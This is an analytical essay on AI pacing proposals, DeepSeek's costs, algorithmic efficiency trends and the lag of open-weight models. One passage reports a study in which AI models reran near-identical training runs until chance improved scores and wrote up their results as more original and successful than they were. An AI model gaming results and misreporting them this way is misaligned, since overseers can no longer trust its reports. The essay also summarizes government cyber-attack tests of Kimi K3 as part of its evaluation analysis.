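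Liang had a financial motive too, since telling investors that compute is the bottleneck gives them a reason to fund it. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) described computing power as the round's central priority. His sums also look pessimistic. If a GB300 costs about $60,000 with its share of the server, 50,000 of them cost $3 billion, less than half of the 50 billion yuan that he said would not be enough. His remark makes sense only if he was also allowing for research and running costs, or for the difficulty of getting American chips.

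Still, his remarks to investors were not what someone selling cheap training would want them to hear. He presented DeepSeek's low costs as an advantage in serving customers, and expected Chinese AI to be cheaper in the same way as other Chinese goods. He also said that lower costs let a company with limited compute train a larger model, which supports the amplification argument that developers spend their savings on more capability.

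His account of DeepSeek's chips roughly matches that of SemiAnalysis, which is known for exposing how much the company really spends. According to 凤凰网科技, DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what its American rivals had. SemiAnalysis had estimated 50,000 chips and identified about 20,000 of them as H100s and H800s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, which do about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, the total was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. The two figures come from different years, and DeepSeek bought chips in between, so the match may be partly coincidence.

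Liang's remarks weaken one objection to pacing, the fear that DeepSeek would soon take over the frontier if the leaders slowed down. His second funding round makes that fear somewhat more plausible, but even if the whole $15.7 billion went on chips, it would be less than a third of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone.

### Who gains from a slowdown

American companies face the same kind of suspicion. Columnist Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that a multibillion-dollar race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, goes further and concludes that the companies' real aim is to keep their dominance of the market. It points out that Amodei published his essay the day after news broke of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion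 from a stock listing, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. One of its experts, Zhang Xiaorong, says the slowdown could let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership". Another, Liu Dian, says audits and safety tests would slow newcomers more than established companies, which can absorb the cost.

李煜华 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *美国AI减速论暗战背后*, explains how a slowdown could be profitable for the leading AI companies. If they release new models less often, each model earns money for longer before they have to pay for the next one. None of them dares to slow down alone, so each has a reason to want an agreement to slow down together.

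Cheap rivals weaken this motive. In the earlier example based on Dean Ball's account of the industry, a leading model earned $500 million a month above its running costs until a competitor matched it. If every developer slowed down and the model stayed ahead for three more months, it would earn another $1.5 billion. But if only the American leaders slowed down while cheap open-weight developers continued at full speed, the leaders would wait longer for their next model without keeping their customers any longer, and could lose money. A slowdown is profitable for the leaders mainly if it also slows their followers, or if the followers depend on the leaders for their progress.

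Amodei's plan includes measures against developers trying to catch up, such as export controls and restrictions on distillation. A company protecting its profits would ask for these, but so would someone who sincerely feared that a less careful developer would take the lead, and we can't tell from the plan alone which motive is stronger.

The companies' conduct might tell us more. Global Times argues that a company that believed in slowing down would do so, and lists Anthropic's compute purchases, including more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. But a company can keep serving customers while pacing development, and much of that compute could go to them. Global Times also cites OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, but Altman had not yet endorsed the slowdown. Its better point was that Anthropic had not yet slowed its own work. Since then, Anthropic has postponed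 its next pre-training run and adopted its short waiting period for new models. These steps have required some sacrifice, though so far a small one.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) proposes a harder test, observing that Amodei is very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing. However, a critic can find a selfish reason for delaying a listing too. Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026 and gave safety work as one reason, but 李煜华 thinks the delay also spares OpenAI from having to explain its losses to public shareholders.

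李煜华's account of the whole industry has the same problem. 李煜华 argues that Anthropic wants a slowdown because it is ahead and can turn its safety work into an industry standard, while Elon Musk wants one because his company xAI is behind and needs time to catch up. Both explanations could be true, but Meta is also behind, and Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. If self-interest can explain support from a company that is ahead and both support and opposition from companies that are behind, it doesn't predict much about who will support pacing.

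Hsiao (2026) fairly concludes in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on AI companies, which have to pay for successive rounds of research while building enough capacity to serve their customers. But Hsiao notes that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure prompted their calls for a slowdown. The stock listing doesn't show what motivated the calls either. By 李煜华's figures, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $47 billion a year in May, and investors expected $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. A chief executive who needs buyers to believe in that growth takes a risk by telling them that progress should slow down.

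People who accuse the companies of self-interest have interests of their own. David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. But Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money when new companies can challenge old ones. The charge could still be right, but rules that limit competition can also protect the public. Costly drug trials, for example, protect large pharmaceutical companies from small ones and keep dangerous drugs off the market. Whether a pacing law would do more to protect incumbents or the public depends on what it requires and whom it applies to.

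Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the calls for pacing may be both sincere and strategically useful to the companies making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, and infers that the industry should not police itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. I think Karpf is right to treat financial motives as a reason to want an independent regulator, however dangerous one thinks AI is.

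### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan remarks that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump had in fact condemned the idea of a slowdown. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

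Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy whom Stan cites, says that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. In the essay, Amodei does ask for talks with China and also asks the United States not to sell it powerful chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan also cites, adds that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is true. Neither fact shows that Amodei's fears are insincere, and the Chinese government has its own reason to cast doubt on them, because his plan would restrict Chinese companies.

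Suspicion of this kind makes pacing less feasible even when unfounded. 李煜华 compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. If a joint slowdown relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside auditors, existing American standards could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. If China refused to join, others would accuse it of neglecting safety. A government that sees the offer this way will want terms it can verify for itself and probably some relief from export controls.

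### What outsiders can check

The main claims differ a good deal in how much they depend on trust:

| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | What outsiders can check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's final run cost about $5.6 million | DeepSeek | The arithmetic, from the model's public size and the speed of its chips | The amount of training text |
| High-Flyer bet against Nvidia | DeepSeek's competitors | Nothing without trading records | The whole claim |
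| DeepSeek's prices cover its equipment costs | DeepSeek | The cost of running its open-weight models | How efficiently DeepSeek runs them |
| DeepSeek cannot afford to train the largest models | DeepSeek when it raises money; supporters of export controls | The price of the chips Liang listed | The size of the largest American models, which their developers keep secret |
| Pacing would protect the leaders from competition | Venture capitalists; Chinese developers | The text of proposed laws and the cost of complying | How regulators would apply them |
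| American companies want pacing for the money | Their critics | Whether they slow down when it costs them | Their private reasons |
| Frontier models are becoming dangerous | Companies that sell safety as a strength; supporters of regulation | Published incidents and tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models |

Some of these claims may soon be easier to check. If DeepSeek lists its shares, it will have to publish accounts, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, and false statements in them will carry legal penalties. If Anthropic gives outside evaluators the access it has promised, they will be able to examine unreleased models and check whether the company keeps to its own waiting period. Their reports will be more credible if Anthropic can't choose which of their findings to publish.

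## How fast the cost of a given capability falls, and whom this helps

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million in late 2024. If the cost of matching a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a run as good as V3's would have cost about $350,000 in late 2026. If it falls tenfold a year, the run would have cost $56,000. Suppose a new model could break into most company networks, and small groups could train their own once the cost had fallen a hundredfold. Defenders would then have more than three years at the slower rate, but only two at the faster one.

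### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by the compute they save. They choose a level of performance, find out how much training compute developers needed to reach it on two dates, and divide the earlier figure by the later one. If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP the next, efficiency improved fourfold.

The simplest way to do this for many models is to pick a score, plot every model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and read the yearly saving off the slope of a line through those points. MIRI drew such lines for a range of scores, combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of benchmark results. Because each line rests on only a few models, the results are noisy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives an absurd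 example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute to train, and a fivefold saving every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits one equation to a large set of models, relating each model's prediction error to its parameters, its training text and its date. It found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold saving each year, usually rounded to three, and about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. But the method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any one time, which is false. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that progress might be up to nine times slower than the equation implies.

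A third approach is to run experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same error. This isolates each innovation's contribution, but it would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. Gundlach's later work, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the yearly gain at only about 1.6-fold when the size of the model and its data stay fixed.

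The main estimates, several of which come from Ho's survey, are far apart:

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation fitted to many models, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, later data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Fitted equation | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
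| MIRI, 2025 | Lines through record-setting models | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | Sensitive to the extrapolation |
| Gundlach | Fixed model size and data | 1.6× | A low-end figure |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Ho's guess is higher than most of the others partly because it includes the stages after pre-training, where reasoning models get much of their ability. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his numbers might change from day to day. A simpler comparison implies a lower rate, a gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

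Several well-known estimates put the fall in cost at roughly three- to fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. These estimates measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The eight-month figure is based on pre-training compute, and the six-month figure on a guess by Amodei. The seven-and-a-half-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks what customers pay to run models. That price fell five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score, and about threefold after the researchers removed the effects of competition and cheaper chips.

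Much of the measured saving in compute may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the designs are not that different. He thinks better data, including text written by other models, explains a large part of the gain. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model, not the compute used to train the "teacher" model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute. A follower can save compute this way only after someone else has trained the teacher.

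### Gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest historical gains saved proportionally more compute at larger scales, whereas most estimates assume that a better method saves everyone the same proportion. They compared the LSTM, a design that was common before 2017, with the Transformer, on which nearly all of today's language models are based. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage grew to about 350-fold.

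Most of the later refinements they tested, such as different ways of encoding word order, saved about the same small proportion of compute at every size. A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and text increased efficiency another 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. This change and the switch to Transformers made up 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain was 3,360-fold by 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in the older estimate. For the smallest models, all the innovations together produced a gain of less than 100-fold over the same 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year.

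A developer who kept training small models saw slow progress, while one whose budget kept growing saw fast progress, partly because a few inventions helped more at larger scale. Suppose a new method doubles the effective compute a developer gets from 10²⁴ FLOP and quadruples what it gets from 10²⁶ FLOP. A leader with 10²⁶ FLOP then goes from 100 to 200 times the effective compute of a follower with 10²⁴.

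An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is 100, a leader with T = 1,000 scores 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. A follower with T = 10 lacks the compute to use these algorithms fully, so it scores 10 × 10 = 100. If A doubles, the leader's score doubles but the follower's does not change.

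The real pattern is certainly milder, and the evidence for it is thin. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nor does it establish how fast costs will fall from here. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. A fast historical rate may therefore mean only that developers kept buying more chips.

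### Budgets of $1 billion and $10 million

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out who gains when training gets cheaper. They describe the same access and performance effects that Epoch AI later applied to DeepSeek, and their model has two steps. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on the price of chips, and compute buys performance at a rate that depends on algorithms:

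performance = fₐ(compute), where compute = fₕ(money)

Both functions improve over time. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less every year, and a fixed budget buys more performance.

A fourfold gain in efficiency lets a leader that spends $1 billion on a training run do what would have cost $4 billion with last year's methods. A smaller developer that spends $10 million can do what would have cost $40 million. The leader still has 100 times as much effective compute. But if models become useful for some kind of cyberattack at a level that cost $30 million last year, the smaller developer can now reach that level for the first time. If some worse danger begins at a level that would have cost $3 billion with last year's methods, the leader has just become the first to reach it.

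A constant ratio is therefore reassuring if the worry is who is ahead, but not if it is what a small group can do. If the gain were fourfold for the leader and only twofold for the smaller developer, the smaller developer would reach the equivalent of $20 million and have to wait another year to cross the $30 million level.

Pilz and colleagues describe how a dangerous capability spreads. A large investor gets it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then, the large investor has a much stronger model, which might help with defence. They warn that this defence may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where a stronger model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to design.

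They first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. They then relax these assumptions, and the first two changes mostly favour the leaders. Large investors increase their spending faster than others, and have become more secretive about their methods. The spending gap has since become enormous. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. It is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. (DeepSeek's spending has also grown quickly, so the ratio need not rise every year.)

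The third assumption works in the other direction. If a leader publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, others get the capability without paying for training. The leaders' advantage can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them brings little benefit.

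Secrecy delays the spread of capabilities but might not prevent it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether AI systems with small budgets eventually catch up. According to the paper, private innovations could slow these systems substantially, but in its model they still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared across the field. For pacing, though, the length of the delay matters more than whether they eventually catch up.

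### How long the leaders have a capability to themselves

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today, and many people will be able to afford it when it costs $10 million. The cost then has to fall a hundredfold. If it falls by a factor of r each year:

years until wide access = ln 100 ÷ ln r

The cost takes 4.2 years to fall a hundredfold if it falls threefold a year, 3.3 years at fourfold and 2.0 years at tenfold. At the two ends of Ho's range, it takes 6.6 years or 14 months. If the leaders train the model today, only developers with very large budgets can have the capability during that time.

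Most efficiency estimates leave out the price of chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, growing about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would make costs fall 4.2-fold a year, and wide access would come after 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

Now suppose that costs normally fall fourfold a year and the leaders wait a year before training the model. The result depends on what happens to efficiency while they wait, and afterwards:

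| Case | Leaders have the capability after | It costs $10 million after | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| One-year wait, efficiency still improves fourfold a year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One-year wait, 2.5-fold gain in that year, then fourfold | 1 year | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| One-year wait, 2.5-fold a year from now on | 1 year | 5.0 years | 4.0 years |

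In the third case, the price is $400 million after the wait. It has to fall another 40-fold, which takes ln 40 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.7 years. Wide access comes four months later than without the wait, but the leaders have the capability to themselves for eight fewer months.

If efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, defenders have 3.3 years to prepare whether the leaders wait or not. If the leaders wait, the only difference is that defenders don't have the model for the first year, which matters for defences that need it, such as finding flaws in software. Someone who mainly fears that the leaders' own model will escape control gains a full year in every row except the first.

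A one-year wait followed by a return to full speed can't lengthen the exclusive period in this calculation. Even if efficiency didn't improve during that year, the leaders would have the same 3.3 years, starting a year later. The exclusive period gets longer only if efficiency improves more slowly after the capability appears, as in the last row. A sustained slowdown that includes efficiency research is therefore a much better defence against misuse than a single pause in large training runs.

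These figures depend on some strong assumptions:

- The $10 million threshold is arbitrary. DeepSeek's accounts and those of its competitors suggest that a serious follower needs about $100 million a year, and at fourfold a year the price of the run would fall to that level in only 1.7 years.
- Smaller developers' budgets stay fixed. If theirs doubled every year, starting from $10 million, they could afford the capability after 2.2 years.
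- Efficiency gains are the same at every scale. If small budgets gain less, wide access comes later.
- Everyone has to train their own model. The exclusive period ends at once if someone publishes or steals a model with the capability.

### Whether slower leaders would slow the fall in cost

Nobody has measured how much a slowdown would reduce the yearly gain. The 2.5-fold gain in the table is an illustration, equal to about two-thirds of a normal year's progress on a logarithmic scale.

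Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to expect some reduction. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Without larger runs, developers can't get the gains that appear only at scale, and they may not learn which methods produce them. A method could even look worse than the old one in small tests and better in large ones. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

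However, if a rule held compute constant, researchers would probably change what they look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods may have suited large runs because developers were planning larger runs. With the size of runs fixed, developers would have more reason to look for savings at that size, and those savings would also be more useful to followers with few chips.

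Better data might also keep costs falling. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than methods that need scale. A limit on the size of training runs would leave much of the work on improving data unaffected.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and hopes this will help with future pacing efforts. The measure could be used to cap how good pre-trained models may become, but developers could still improve a model after pre-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models with equally good pre-training rose about half as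 fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (the 95% range is 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from given, a cap on pre-training could at most halve the speed of progress.

The effect on followers also depends on how open the leaders are. If a leading company keeps an efficient method secret, only that company's costs fall, so slowing its research does little to delay the point when others can afford a dangerous model.

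### AI as an efficiency researcher

The historical rates mostly come from years when people did nearly all of the research. If AI doubled the speed of efficiency research, each year would bring two years' progress, so a cost that had been falling fourfold a year would fall sixteenfold. A hundredfold fall would then take 1.7 years instead of 3.3.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (October 2026) directly tested whether AI could do such research alone. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each, no internet access and a strong existing training method to improve on. They compared the results with a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published this technique too late for either model to have seen it.

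Neither model found a technique comparable to the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after adjusting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original and successful than they were. A company using these models would therefore have to pay people to check all their work.

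Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in their training data. They still did not fully match it, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single technique, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results.

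There is stronger evidence that AI can speed up research without doing all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Having agents monitor runs saves researchers time and may let them test more ideas, but it doesn't by itself produce a more efficient training method.

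OpenAI's pre-training progress sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used perplexity figures that Pachocki published for 13 of the company's models. It found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This fits Amodei's impression that AI is accelerating AI research, but it could also reflect a large increase in compute, since a graph of perplexity against release date can't separate bigger runs from better methods. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of text.

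In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. But people developed some of the deeper advances, including Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters that cut training time by 21%.

If AI takes over the research, other limits will remain. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Ho thinks the need for large training runs will probably prevent the most extreme acceleration. He sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research.

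Automated research will probably help the leading developers first. They have the most chips for testing ideas and the strongest models, which they can often use for some time before anyone else. Automated research is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A developer with $10 million a year could equip 16 researchers at that rate but would have almost nothing left for training. Cheaper open-weight models would lower the bill but might do the work less well.

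Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones applies directly to this kind of research. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would too. If most new efficiency gains come to depend on the leaders' best models, and the methods spread, a longer wait would also slow the fall in cost for followers. If followers can do much the same research with open-weight models, the wait would slow only the companies that observe it.

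## How far cheaper developers trail the frontier, and how much they copy from it

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, and testers disagreed about how far it trailed the best American models. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched models that were about two months old. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If the leaders alone slowed down, they would lose a two-month lead four times as fast as an eight-month one, so the case for pacing depends a good deal on which estimate is closer to the truth.

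### Why the measurements disagree

CAISI gave the models nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It committed itself to these tests in advance, and two of the sets are not public. It then fitted a formula that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's ability scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

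The gap was much wider on some tests than on others. V4-Pro got 90% on a public test of graduate-level science, against 96% for GPT-5.5, and the two models tied on one mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can train for public tests, and the questions can leak into training text by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. But V4-Pro also did badly on a public hacking test that DeepSeek had not included in its own report (an estimated 32%, against 71%), so test secrecy doesn't fully explain the differences. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but the LessWrong analysis makes bias a less likely explanation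 for its result.

Estimates of the lag also differ depending on which leading model the follower is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options. Suppose the leaders release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 120 in May, and a follower releases one that scores 110 in July. The follower is six months behind the nearest lower-scoring model, two months behind the nearest higher-scoring one, and four months behind the point where a straight line between them reaches 110.

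*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the nearest closed model above it in score, which gives the shortest lags. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. On this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, 64 days.

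These lags are measured on the day of release, when they are smallest. K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on 3 December, but by then it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed since its release. A follower that releases a model every 100 days is on average about 50 days further behind than it is on release days.

Averages over several months avoid this problem. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from data collected by the research group METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. The closed models' task length was 1.74 times that of the open ones and doubled every 5.5 months:

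lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that the open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in under a year. But if open models are improving quickly because their developers can copy closed ones, their progress will slow as the gap closes.

Lags in hacking ability matter most for the preparation argument. Import AI (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for models released by mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same Claude model to be the nearest match in hacking, but put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight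 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a longer lag for the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Progress Index | 4.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Nine sets of tasks | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 | CAISI |
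| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Progress Index | 2.1 | Raschka |

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The LessWrong analysis found that it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different Artificial Analysis index and finds nearly the opposite: the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and has recently been about two to three and a half months. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the trend can look very different depending on which model it starts with.

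Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think a single trend line is a mistake because each benchmark suits the models of its time and stops being useful for comparison once most models score well. Their August analysis for SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and uses different tests for each. With each new era, the time open models take to match the closed model that began it has halved. However, this pattern rests on only two halvings and on a judgment about where each era starts. By the time open models match the model that began an era, the leaders have usually released better ones, so open models still trail the frontier.

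### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures compare released models, but the frontier includes unreleased ones. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The wait can be long: OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Followers also spend time preparing their models for release, so the lag between finished models is:

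true lag = public lag + leader's wait before release − follower's wait before release

Suppose an open-weight model comes out three months after a closed one of equal ability. If the leader waited four months to release its finished model and the follower waited one, the follower is six months behind in development. A longer wait by the leader would make the follower look even closer. If the leader had waited another two months, the public lag would be one month, though neither company's research had changed speed.

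The public lag is still the better measure of when a capability becomes available for anyone to misuse, but the true lag better shows how much time the leaders could give up before a follower passed them.

### Kimi K3 arrives early

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. One ranking based on users' preferences put K3 first. CAISI had found Moonshot's November 2025 model only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1, so Moonshot had improved quickly.

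K3 was less impressive on harder tests. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the frontier overall and guessed six. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking skills and report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

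They also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April. So K3 was about three months behind if one success is enough, but further behind if an attacker needs a model that usually succeeds. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how K3 would do against a well-defended company.

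Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. It uses the same base model as its predecessor, with more post-training (the stages after pre-training). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. Its score rose from 58% to 95% on one hacking test, but by only two to five percentage points on tests of hard academic questions. On a test of scientific computing in Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro got 38%, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 63% and GPT-6 Astra 68%. A follower can therefore close much of the gap in some practical skills within 14 weeks without pre-training a new model, but remain well behind in others.

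### What K3 may have cost

A short lag supports the catch-up argument only if the follower got that close cheaply, and Moonshot has not said what K3 cost. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the widely reported $4.6 million training cost of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, was "not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He added that the cost is hard to determine because much of it goes on research and experiments.

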